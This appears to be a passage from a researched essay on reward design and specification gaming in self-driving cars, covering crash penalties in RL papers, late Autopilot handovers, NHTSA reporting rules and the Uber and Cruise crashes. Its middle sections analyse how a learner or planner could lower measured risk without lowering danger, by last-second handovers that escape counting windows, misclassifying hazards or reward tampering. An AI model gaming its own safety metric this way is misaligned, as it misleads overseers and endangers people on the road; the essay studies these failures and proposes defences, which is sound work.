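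This answers the objection that a realistic penalty makes learning impossible in principle, but learning may still be very difficult in practice. A car that meets the target of one crash per million kilometres crashes once in about 100,000 trips, so training would rarely include a crash, the event that dominates the objective. Knox and colleagues did not test the method and list a practical demonstration as future work.

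Their other suggestion is to start from a policy that can already drive. Developers of end-to-end driving models now commonly do this, using reinforcement learning only to refine a model that already imitates human drivers, as in *World Engine*. If a model rarely crashes, the crash penalty can be much larger before standing still earns more reward than driving. The penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour should also discourage the model from stopping permanently, since human drivers seldom do that mid-trip.

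### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still use many of the same terms. Delavari and colleagues found that the most common ones included penalties for collisions, rewards for keeping to a target speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre. They criticise designers for adding all the terms into a single number, which hides the trade-offs between safety, speed and comfort. One system they describe avoids this by training separate agents for safety and speed and giving safety priority.

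One system that combines imitation with reinforcement learning gives every action by an expert driver the same high reward. The expert was CARLA's built-in autopilot, and about 10 per cent of its recorded actions were poor. The same manoeuvre could also earn a high reward when the expert performed it and a low one when the learner tried it, which can destabilise training.

The invented example is realistic. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a car 100 points for getting through an intersection and takes away 50 for a collision. On these two terms alone, a car that crashes twice for every success scores zero. The full function also has terms for smooth driving and for staying near a reference line, and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance to the destination. A car keeps incurring this last penalty while it waits, so the reward favours driving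 even more.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalises hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (15 points) more than hitting another vehicle (10 points). Arriving earns 25 points, so on these terms alone, three successful trips offset five collisions with pedestrians. Leaving the road also deducts 15 points, so driving off an empty road is penalised as heavily as hitting a cyclist. However, safe reinforcement learning usually also penalises or limits risk separately, so these numbers need not determine how the car drives.

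*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) designs its reward more carefully. It trains a driving policy on recorded scenes and scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, its score for the whole period is −5. The car therefore loses any points it earned earlier in that period, whereas under the original CARLA reward it keeps the points it earned before a crash. Standing still earns no progress reward but scores higher than a crash within the period, as the preference check requires.

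The same function deals with the parked-car problem by multiplying the reward for progress by factors for lane position, comfort, time to collision and other aspects of driving. Each factor is at least 0.1, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress but never makes it negative. The function separately deducts points for coming close to a collision or to the edge of the drivable area. The accepted crash risk may still be high. If an uneventful period earned 10 points, driving would have a higher expected reward than standing still until the probability of a crash reached two thirds, not counting the reward the car would miss after crashing.

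In self-play, many simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives each agent 1 point for reaching its goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Agents keep driving after a collision, so an agent that crashes once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25 points, compared with 0 for an agent that stays parked. An agent's total score falls to zero when it has four collisions for every three successful trips.

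Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, deliberately train agents with different attitudes to crashing. They adopt the rewards of an earlier self-play system, Gigaflow. An agent gets 0.25 points for each waypoint along its route. For hitting another vehicle at speed v, in metres per second, it receives

R = −C × (1 + 0.1v)

where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a collision costs the most careful agents 2 points, or eight waypoints. An agent with a C of 0.1 loses 0.2 points, less than it gets for one waypoint, and can carry on driving. If C is at least 0.5, the collision ends the agent's run, so it also loses all the waypoints it has not yet reached.

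Many of these agents would fail the checks, but Sisask et al. want a diverse set of drivers, and a realistic simulation needs some reckless ones. The network also receives the value of C as an input, so a developer can presumably request a careful driver from the same network. Even at the highest available setting, the penalty for a crash is limited. These examples show that published rewards still accept crash rates that nobody would allow on the road, though they do not show what is typical of recent research.

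Designers can now automate part of the preference check. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions for a racing game. Peter Stone, who co-wrote the earlier survey with Knox, is one of the authors. Agents train on the most promising functions, and a second model compares their driving in pairs. The system then uses these comparisons to filter the next batch of reward functions before any agent trains on them. If a reward function agrees with P out of N comparisons, its score is

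(2P − N) / N

A reward function that agrees with 80 out of 100 comparisons scores 0.6, and one that assigns rewards at random would score about 0. With some human feedback, the method produced racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that beats top human players.

The filter checks only which of two drives scores higher. It would accept either a penalty of 50 or a penalty of 10 million, provided that both put the drives in the same order. It has no earlier behaviour to test in the first round, and in later rounds it can test only what earlier agents have done. For road driving, a designer would have to add comparisons involving a parked car or a rare crash, and would still need to calculate the indifference point.

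### Few reported loopholes

Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers like the one that kept the boat circling in its lagoon. The subtle case in their survey is the racing-game car that kept to the middle of the track. They suspect that designers remove blatant loopholes by trial and error, because someone who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward before publishing. Delavari and colleagues list sparse and poorly shaped rewards among the limitations of research with CARLA, but do not list reward exploitation separately.

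This is only weak evidence that such exploits are rare, because subtle cases are hard to recognise in many papers. Most of the eight closely examined papers with shaping compared their final policies only by measures such as the success rate, not by return. If a car with a good success rate sometimes crashes, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or the reward made the risk worthwhile.

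Results also depend on the choice of test. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 different evaluation metrics in the CARLA literature. Most studies used only a few of the simulator's towns, especially two with fairly simple streets. Good results may partly reflect familiarity with those streets, which would be a failure to generalise rather than specification gaming.

Measures from real roads can also mislead without anyone intending it. California requires companies to report every collision involving their test cars, and how far the cars drive per disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a safety driver who intervenes early can prevent collisions but make the disengagement figure worse. Waiting longer can have the opposite effect, so the two figures together are more informative than either alone.

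A driving policy can also exploit other errors in a simulator, as an agent did in a learned model of Doom where fireballs vanished. Delavari and colleagues warn that simulations often ignore errors in steering and braking, which makes safety margins look larger than they are. In one CARLA method, the software could not calculate the result of a dangerous action, so it recorded the current situation as the outcome. They do not report that any agent exploited this. But the dangerous action then appears to change nothing, so the learner needs some other signal to learn that it was dangerous.

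## Lowering the measured risk without lowering the danger

Suppose a company scores its driving software by the collisions that the car's own system records. Safer driving improves this score, but so does anything that keeps a collision out of the record. Measured risk is what the car's sensors, models and records compute, while danger is what people on and near the road actually face. Three quantities determine how far the record reflects the danger:

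M = N × d × a

If the software's driving causes N collisions, the system detects a share d of them, and the company attributes a share a of the detected ones to the software, then M = N × d × a collisions count towards the score. People are better off only if N falls or the collisions become less severe, but M also falls when d or a does.

In an invented example, a car has 10 collisions in a year and the company counts them all. After an update, the car still has 10 collisions, but it hands control to the human driver in the last second before 6 of them. The company attributes those 6 to the driver and counts only the other 4, so measured risk falls by 60 per cent although harm is unchanged. If the sudden handovers also startle drivers into one extra crash, harm rises by 10 per cent while the company still counts 4 collisions.

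The table lists ways to lower a measured risk score without making people any safer. The optimiser can be a planner, a learning algorithm or a company.

| Strategy | What the optimiser must control | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Handing control back just before impact | The moment of release | Observed in crashes, but not as a way to improve a score |
| Shifting collisions onto other road users | Braking and steering in traffic, or the rules on blame | Rear-end crashes after unexpected braking observed; doing this for a score is possible in principle |
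| Missing light contacts | The detection threshold, or how the car hits things | Unrecorded crashes observed; a car that seeks out such contacts is speculation |
| Classing uncertain objects as harmless | The output of perception | Misclassification observed; learning it to lower a risk estimate is possible in principle |
| Refusing to move, or stopping where this endangers others | When and where the car stops | Learners that stay parked observed in simulation, and obstructive cars observed on the road, though not for the sake of a score |
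| Intervening less often in road tests | Instructions to safety drivers, and the choice of routes | Possible in principle |

No published investigation seems to have found a car on the road that adopted one of these strategies because it improved a score.

### Handing control back before impact

The best-documented late handovers involve Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles at the scene of an earlier accident while using Autopilot. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) analyses sixteen such crashes, including some with road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

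That leaves a driver almost no time to react. The drivers could have seen the danger earlier, since the available videos show the scene was visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. But in the eleven crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between 2 and 5 seconds before impact, although all the cars registered hands on the wheel. A company that counted only crashes in which Autopilot was on at impact would leave out cases in which Autopilot had driven the car towards the obstacle until the last second.

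The finding does not show that Autopilot released control to keep crashes out of the record. NHTSA reports only an average, gives no reason for the releases and does not suggest that anyone meant to influence the statistics. The releases could also have ordinary causes. A driver who brakes at the last moment switches Autopilot off. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes, and it may have ended Autopilot's control in some of those.

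Tesla's counting rule makes a hidden motive even less plausible. Tesla stated in its 2020 Impact Report that it counts any crash if Autopilot switched off within the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts if Autopilot switches off one second before impact. Tesla uses the same five seconds for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable system, which also needs an attentive driver. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reports the company's explanation that this rule covers cases "where the system aborts on its own shortly before impact". The rule is sensible, but outsiders must rely on Tesla's account of how it applies it.

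Some crashes happen outside the five-second window. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises the later stages of the investigation, describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering. The cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted out of its lane or changed direction. In 43 cases the crash followed within five seconds. The other 12 may be missing from Tesla's figures if the company doesn't count cruise control alone as using Autopilot.

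NHTSA uses a much longer window. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes under a standing order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It can cover a crash if the system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, or if someone tried and failed to switch the system on during that time.

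At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds and about 830 metres in thirty. To escape NHTSA's 30-second window, a system would have to hand over control almost a kilometre before the collision, usually long before it could predict one. But a long window also includes crashes the system did not cause, such as when a driver takes over on a clear road and hits something 25 seconds later. An agency looking for defects can accept this because it can investigate each case, but including those crashes would distort a crash rate.

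A rule that pushes handovers earlier can also make them safer, provided the driver is watching. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, so an attentive driver would have had time to respond. But among 135 incidents where NHTSA could examine the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Handing over six seconds before a crash instead of one would have done little to help a driver who wasn't watching the road.

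Besides setting a time window, the 2025 version of the reporting rule requires a company to report a crash involving driver assistance if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If the only consequence is that a vehicle needs towing, the company has to report the crash if it involved an automated system that does all the driving, but not if it involved driver assistance. For the automated systems, it also has to report crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, and many smaller ones. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the order's survival but criticised it for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting.

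### Letting someone else have the collision

A self-driving car can reduce the number of collisions it is blamed for by braking whenever it is uncertain, which makes the drivers behind it responsible for avoiding a crash. In another invented example, a change in braking prevents 2 collisions with objects ahead but causes 5 in which the self-driving car is hit from behind. If investigators blame the following drivers and the company counts only collisions that are its car's fault, the company records 2 fewer collisions even though the total rises by 3.

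*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical fleet of robotaxis. Other vehicles rear-end them twice as often as they would human-driven cars, and the robotaxis are never at fault. Koopman and Widen based the scenario on reports of real crashes. People commonly attribute low-speed crashes of this kind to unexpected behaviour by the automated car, such as "phantom braking", in which it brakes hard for no reason the driver behind can see.

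Koopman and Widen base another example on a robotaxi crash reported in California in 2022. In the example, a robotaxi turns left across the path of a speeding car. Because that car is in a turn-only lane, the robotaxi's software predicts that it will slow down and turn. When the car keeps going straight, the robotaxi stops in its lane and the two collide, injuring several people. The company argues that the crash should not count against its safety record because the other driver was more at fault. Koopman and Widen reply that the robotaxi could have waited for the other car to pass. Leaving out such crashes would hide poor defensive driving, and defensive driving matters most when other people make mistakes.

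They propose that a company compare both its at-fault crashes and its total crashes with those of human drivers. The 5 rear-end collisions in the invented example would then count against the company in the total. Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving already include crashes regardless of blame. Koopman calls this good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, though he has many objections to the figures.

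Counting all of a car's own collisions still misses crashes it causes without touching anything. For example, a self-driving car might cut into a lane and make a motorcyclist swerve into a barrier. NHTSA's definition of a crash covers this, because a car is involved if its steering, braking or acceleration contributes to someone else's impact. But a company has to report only the crashes it learns of. If the motorcyclist doesn't know which car cut in, and the car doesn't detect the crash, the company may never learn of it.

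To exploit this, an optimiser needs control over braking and steering and some experience of how other drivers react, but not a concept of blame. If the score ignores what happens behind the car, training or testing against it can favour harsh braking, just as the average-speed objective favoured blocking the motorway ramp.

### Contacts and objects that the car doesn't register

A collision can severely injure a person while barely slowing the car. Suppose a two-tonne car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour hits an 80-kilogram person, and for a moment both move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the person is suddenly moving at about 35 kilometres an hour, while the car slows by only about 1.4. A system that detects collisions by abrupt changes in the car's speed could miss this one.

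In *Automated Vehicles* (2025), the Motorcycle Industry Association, a British trade body, warns the UK government that accelerometer-based systems can miss low-impact side collisions that may be serious or fatal for a rider. It asks the government not to authorise any automated system that relies only on hard deceleration to detect collisions. The association represents motorcycle manufacturers and has an interest in the rules, but the physics supports its point. Cameras, microphones and contact sensors could detect many of the collisions that accelerometers miss.

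Crash records from real cars have a related gap. According to NHTSA, Tesla generally receives crash data automatically only when the crash triggers a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the bonnet mechanism that protects pedestrians. In NHTSA's data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of the crashes reported to police. The data also fails to arrive if there is no mobile signal or the crash damages the antenna. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla had received no automatic data.

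This is a low d in the formula, and a car doesn't have to be clever to benefit from it. If a new version of the software brushes against more cyclists but has fewer hard impacts, it will count as an improvement when measured by airbag deployments. The idea that a car would steer towards light contacts because its sensors miss them is more speculative. The car would have to be trained in a setting where such collisions happened often and went unpunished.

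Misjudging an object before impact lowers the predicted risk rather than the number of recorded crashes. Suppose a planner estimates risk by multiplying the chance that a shape is a person by the chance of hitting it. If the shape has a 20 per cent chance of being a person, and the car has a 50 per cent chance of hitting it on its present path, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent. If the perception system estimates only a 2 per cent chance that it's a person, the predicted risk falls to 1 per cent, but anyone standing there is in the same danger. If the car hits them, the crash will still be recorded unless the system also fails to notice the impact.

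Engineers have a legitimate reason to make software less likely to treat uncertain objects as hazards. A car that brakes for every plastic bag as if it were a child will annoy its passengers and endanger the people behind it. Engineers therefore have to set a threshold for braking, and a company that measures needless braking more carefully than near misses will tend to set it too high. The motorcycle association cites research by the Dutch vehicle authority which found that adaptive cruise control often failed to respond to motorcycles. The fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian, also shows how dangerous such errors can be. Neither case is evidence that a system learned to misclassify objects in order to lower its measured risk.

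An ordinary planner couldn't learn this, since it receives the classification from perception and can't alter it. A single network that both estimates risk and drives could learn it if the training penalty depended on its own estimate, because training could then reduce the penalty by reducing the estimate. This would be close to reward tampering. A simple defence is to train in simulation, where the penalty can be calculated from the pedestrians' true positions.

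### Stopping, and staying off difficult roads

Learners that stay parked to avoid crash penalties are a known problem in simulation. On a real road, a stationary car can also block traffic or an ambulance, and the delay will not appear in the collision record. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The letter described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke.

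NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases", according to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). The agency gave the companies until the end of July to propose solutions. The letter is good evidence that cars can obstruct others without crashing, but driving into an emergency scene looks more like a failure to recognise it than an attempt to avoid collisions.

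A safety stop can also cause a collision, as in the left-turn example, where the robotaxi stopped in the path of an oncoming car. Koopman and Widen therefore want designers to account for harm that may occur after a stop, for instance if a train hits the car or the car blocks an ambulance. Moving off again can be dangerous too. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved off and dragged her along. Waymo's criterion for impeded progress should cover some of the harm that a collision count leaves out.

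A self-driving car can lower its collision rate per kilometre by refusing to drive difficult stretches of road. Stopping forever wouldn't lower the rate, because the car would cover no distance. Suppose a car has 1 collision on 9,000 easy kilometres and 9 on 1,000 hard ones, or 10 in 10,000 kilometres altogether. If it refuses the hard stretches, its rate falls to 1 in 9,000 kilometres, a drop of almost 90 per cent. But if its passengers then drive those stretches themselves and also have 9 collisions, people are no safer. The collisions have moved off the car's record, as they do in a last-second handover, but on a larger scale and with plenty of warning for the drivers.

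Keeping an immature system off difficult roads is sensible, and the low rate is accurate for the roads it uses, but comparing that rate with the average for human drivers on all roads is misleading. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A robotaxi could therefore have a much lower fatality rate than the state average without driving any better than people do on the same streets.

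### California's disengagement reports

People sometimes compare companies by the distance their test cars drive per disengagement, which California requires them to report. A company can easily improve this number because it employs and instructs the safety drivers and chooses the routes.

A car with 10 disengagements in 10,000 kilometres averages 1,000 kilometres per disengagement. If the company tells its drivers to wait until a collision seems imminent, and they intervene only 5 times over the same distance, the average doubles to 2,000 kilometres. The software is unchanged, but the tests are more dangerous. The company could also double the original average by adding 10,000 kilometres on quiet roads where nobody needs to intervene.

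California's definition of a disengagement has also left room for judgement. It has covered cases in which the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety, but not every occasion when a driver takes the wheel. A company has to decide afterwards which interventions were necessary, perhaps by simulating what would have happened otherwise, so two honest companies with equally good cars could report quite different numbers.

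It would be hard to prove from the reports alone that a company had gamed them, because a rising distance per disengagement might result from better software, easier roads, more patient drivers or a narrower definition of disengagement. The collision reports are only a limited check, because test fleets are small and crashes are rare. Reports that listed every takeover with its road type and a short recording would be more useful, although companies would object to publishing so much about their software.

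### Who could find these strategies

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can't discover most of these strategies. It treats the output of perception, the detection threshold and the counting rule as fixed, and it can't instruct a safety driver or persuade an investigator to blame someone else. It can find ways of braking and steering that lower the measured risk within its horizon, such as stopping sharply when the cost function omits the car behind.

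If designers let the planner release control, and the cost function stops adding up costs at that point, even a planner that looks only two seconds ahead will calculate a lower cost for a last-second handover than for a crash. It will not find a handover timed to escape a 30-second window, because it would have to release control while the collision was still far beyond its horizon.

A reinforcement learner can connect an action with a much later penalty, but discounting limits how strongly that penalty affects what it learns. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash penalty 31 seconds away keeps only about 4 per cent of its value, so the learner gains little by handing over early enough to avoid NHTSA's window. With a factor of 0.999, the penalty keeps about 73 per cent, and the incentive to hand over early is much stronger, provided the learner can observe something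 half a minute ahead that makes a crash more likely.

Training software can create this incentive by accident. If a simulated drive ends as soon as the car hands control to the human driver, the learner is never penalised for a crash that would have followed. Developers can avoid this by continuing the simulation with a model of a human driver who needs time to react, and penalising the learner for any crash within a set period after the handover. The simulated driver has to be as inattentive as real drivers sometimes are, because otherwise handing over will always be safe in the simulation.

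The company has a longer horizon than the planner or the learner, and it controls things that neither can change. It can also game a metric without anyone intending to. Suppose one version of its software has 8 collisions, all of which count, and another has 10, but 6 of those follow a late handover and don't count. If the company compares only the recorded totals, 8 and 4, it will keep the second version, which is more dangerous, and its engineers may never learn why it scored better.

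A company can also look safer by changing what it compares its cars with. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which ordinary safety equipment hides the harm done by automation. In an invented example, an older fleet of cars has 100 crashes over some distance, a fleet with automatic emergency braking has 80, and the same fleet with automated driving switched on has 90. The company can truthfully say that its automated cars crash 10 per cent less than the older fleet, although switching the automation on raises their crashes by 12.5 per cent. This may happen in practice, since Koopman and Widen cite an estimate that early users of one automation feature crashed 11 per cent more with it on.

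Tesla avoids part of this problem by also comparing its cars with manually driven Teslas, with and without active safety features. Its estimate for the average US driver is less convincing. Tesla counts a major collision in its own cars when an airbag or similar device deploys, but bases the national figure on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. A car can need towing even if no airbag deployed, so the two figures aren't based on quite the same events.

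The comparison figure can also change after publication. In January 2023, Tesla revised its published crash rates for earlier quarters, explaining that it had found events without an airbag deployment and events it had counted more than once. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* reports that the rate with Autopilot fell by only 3.6 per cent on average, but that the rate without Autopilot now closely matched the one Tesla had previously given for cars driven without active safety features. The note argues that this makes the comparison figure too high, since about 93 per cent of drivers keep front crash prevention switched on. If the note is right, the revision made Autopilot look safer by comparison without any change in how the cars drove, though this doesn't prove that Tesla intended to mislead.

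Companies can also report a crash in the wrong category. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of its order, companies reported some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. This moves crashes from one type of system's record to the other's, though nothing suggests that the companies did it to improve their figures.

Outside evidence is the best check on these problems, because the company doesn't control all of it. For its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined 956 crashes using videos, event recorders and data logs, as well as the companies' own reports. It excluded 131 because the information was inconclusive. It also declined to rely on a simple comparison of Tesla's crash counts with those of its competitors, most of which learned about crashes mainly from customers. A company that collects less data will record fewer crashes, so a regulator that ranked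 companies by reported crashes would favour those that collected the least data.

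## Two real crashes: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then moved off again with her underneath it. Both cars followed rules written by engineers, Uber's for emergencies and Cruise's for the moments after a collision, and in both crashes following the rules defeated their purpose. The crashes are a good test of how far the idea of specification gaming extends, because no learning algorithm had searched for a loophole.

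### Tempe: the discarded tracking history

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its investigators had the data the car recorded.

The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a supervising operator behind the wheel. It was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour on a lit road at night. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. Even with gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared (m/s²), a car can stop from that speed in about 65 metres.

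| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | None |
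| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. For example, if a person was 6 metres to the left of the car's lane and a second later was 4.5 metres away, the software could work out that the person would reach the lane in another three seconds. If the classification changed in between, the software had only one position and no speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

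Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, the prediction was wrong. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. The NTSB accepts that a system under development will misclassify objects, but concludes that Uber did not adequately manage the risk.

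### One second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing acceleration faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this action suppression.

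The rule was meant to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, such as phantom braking, which can lead to rear-end crashes. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these 25 followed needless braking, or whether they influenced the rule.

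If the danger remained after the second was up, the software calculated whether braking up to its permitted limit would prevent the collision. If so, the car braked up to that limit. If not, the software sounded a warning and began a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe, so in effect the rule treated a collision at 20 kilometres an hour as no better than one at 60. A car just far enough away to stop would therefore brake hard, but a few metres closer it would barely brake.

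A rough calculation shows what this may have cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police determined that it could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

In theory, full braking at that instant would have stopped the car just in time. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 25 kilometres an hour, rather than the actual speed of about 63.

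At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car needed 27 metres to stop, which was too far. A second limit made the stopping distance even longer, because it let braking increase by only 5 m/s² per second. Starting from zero, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than it had before the impact.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, varying Herzberg's movement across 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. These results are probably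 optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, an independent track test also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

### The operator as a backup

Action suppression was tolerable only if the operator was watching the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads during the trip, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console, where the phone was. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it.

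The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and thinks an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blames Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system because it usually works. It also lists Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

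Uber relied on operators to notice emergencies, but its software gave no signal when it detected one and suppression began. The warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to respond.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with revised software and procedures. The software no longer suppressed braking, and in an emergency it braked even if that would only make the collision less severe. Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. The software also kept an object's history when its classification changed, and took into account that pedestrians may cross away from crosswalks. Uber put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

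In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But it was now testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, on a loop about 1.6 kilometres long, so this doesn't rule out a problem with false alarms at higher speeds.

### San Francisco: two movements

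Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response to the second crash, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline. The evidence is less independent than in the Tempe case. Koopman notes that Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places, and recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

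The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but had to stop in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

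According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman draws a less favourable conclusion from the details. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. By Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later.

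The car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The software detected that the car was no longer moving properly and stopped it, again without identifying that someone was underneath. Without this response to wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. A rule written for mechanical trouble limited the harm caused by the rule for collisions.

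### The minimal risk condition

Koopman calls the second movement an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition", the state that an automated car is supposed to enter when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip, for instance after a fault. A 2018 Arizona executive order, quoted by the NTSB, describes it as a "reasonably safe state" after the driving system fails and gives a complete stop as an example. Koopman warns that the name is an overstatement. The industry standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

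Where the car should stop depends on the situation. A car with a faulty sensor on a busy road is usually safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, and it is also out of other people's way. Keeping out of the way mattered a great deal in San Francisco, where stranded robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency services. A "minimal risk condition" is supposed to be a safe state, but in a ruling on a settlement that Cruise proposed after the crash, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2024) used the term for cases regulators wanted to hear about, in which a Cruise car blocked a lane or stopped close to a railway line.

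Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the rule was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. The car was to pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The woman had first touched the front bumper, but the software classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and so chose to pull over.

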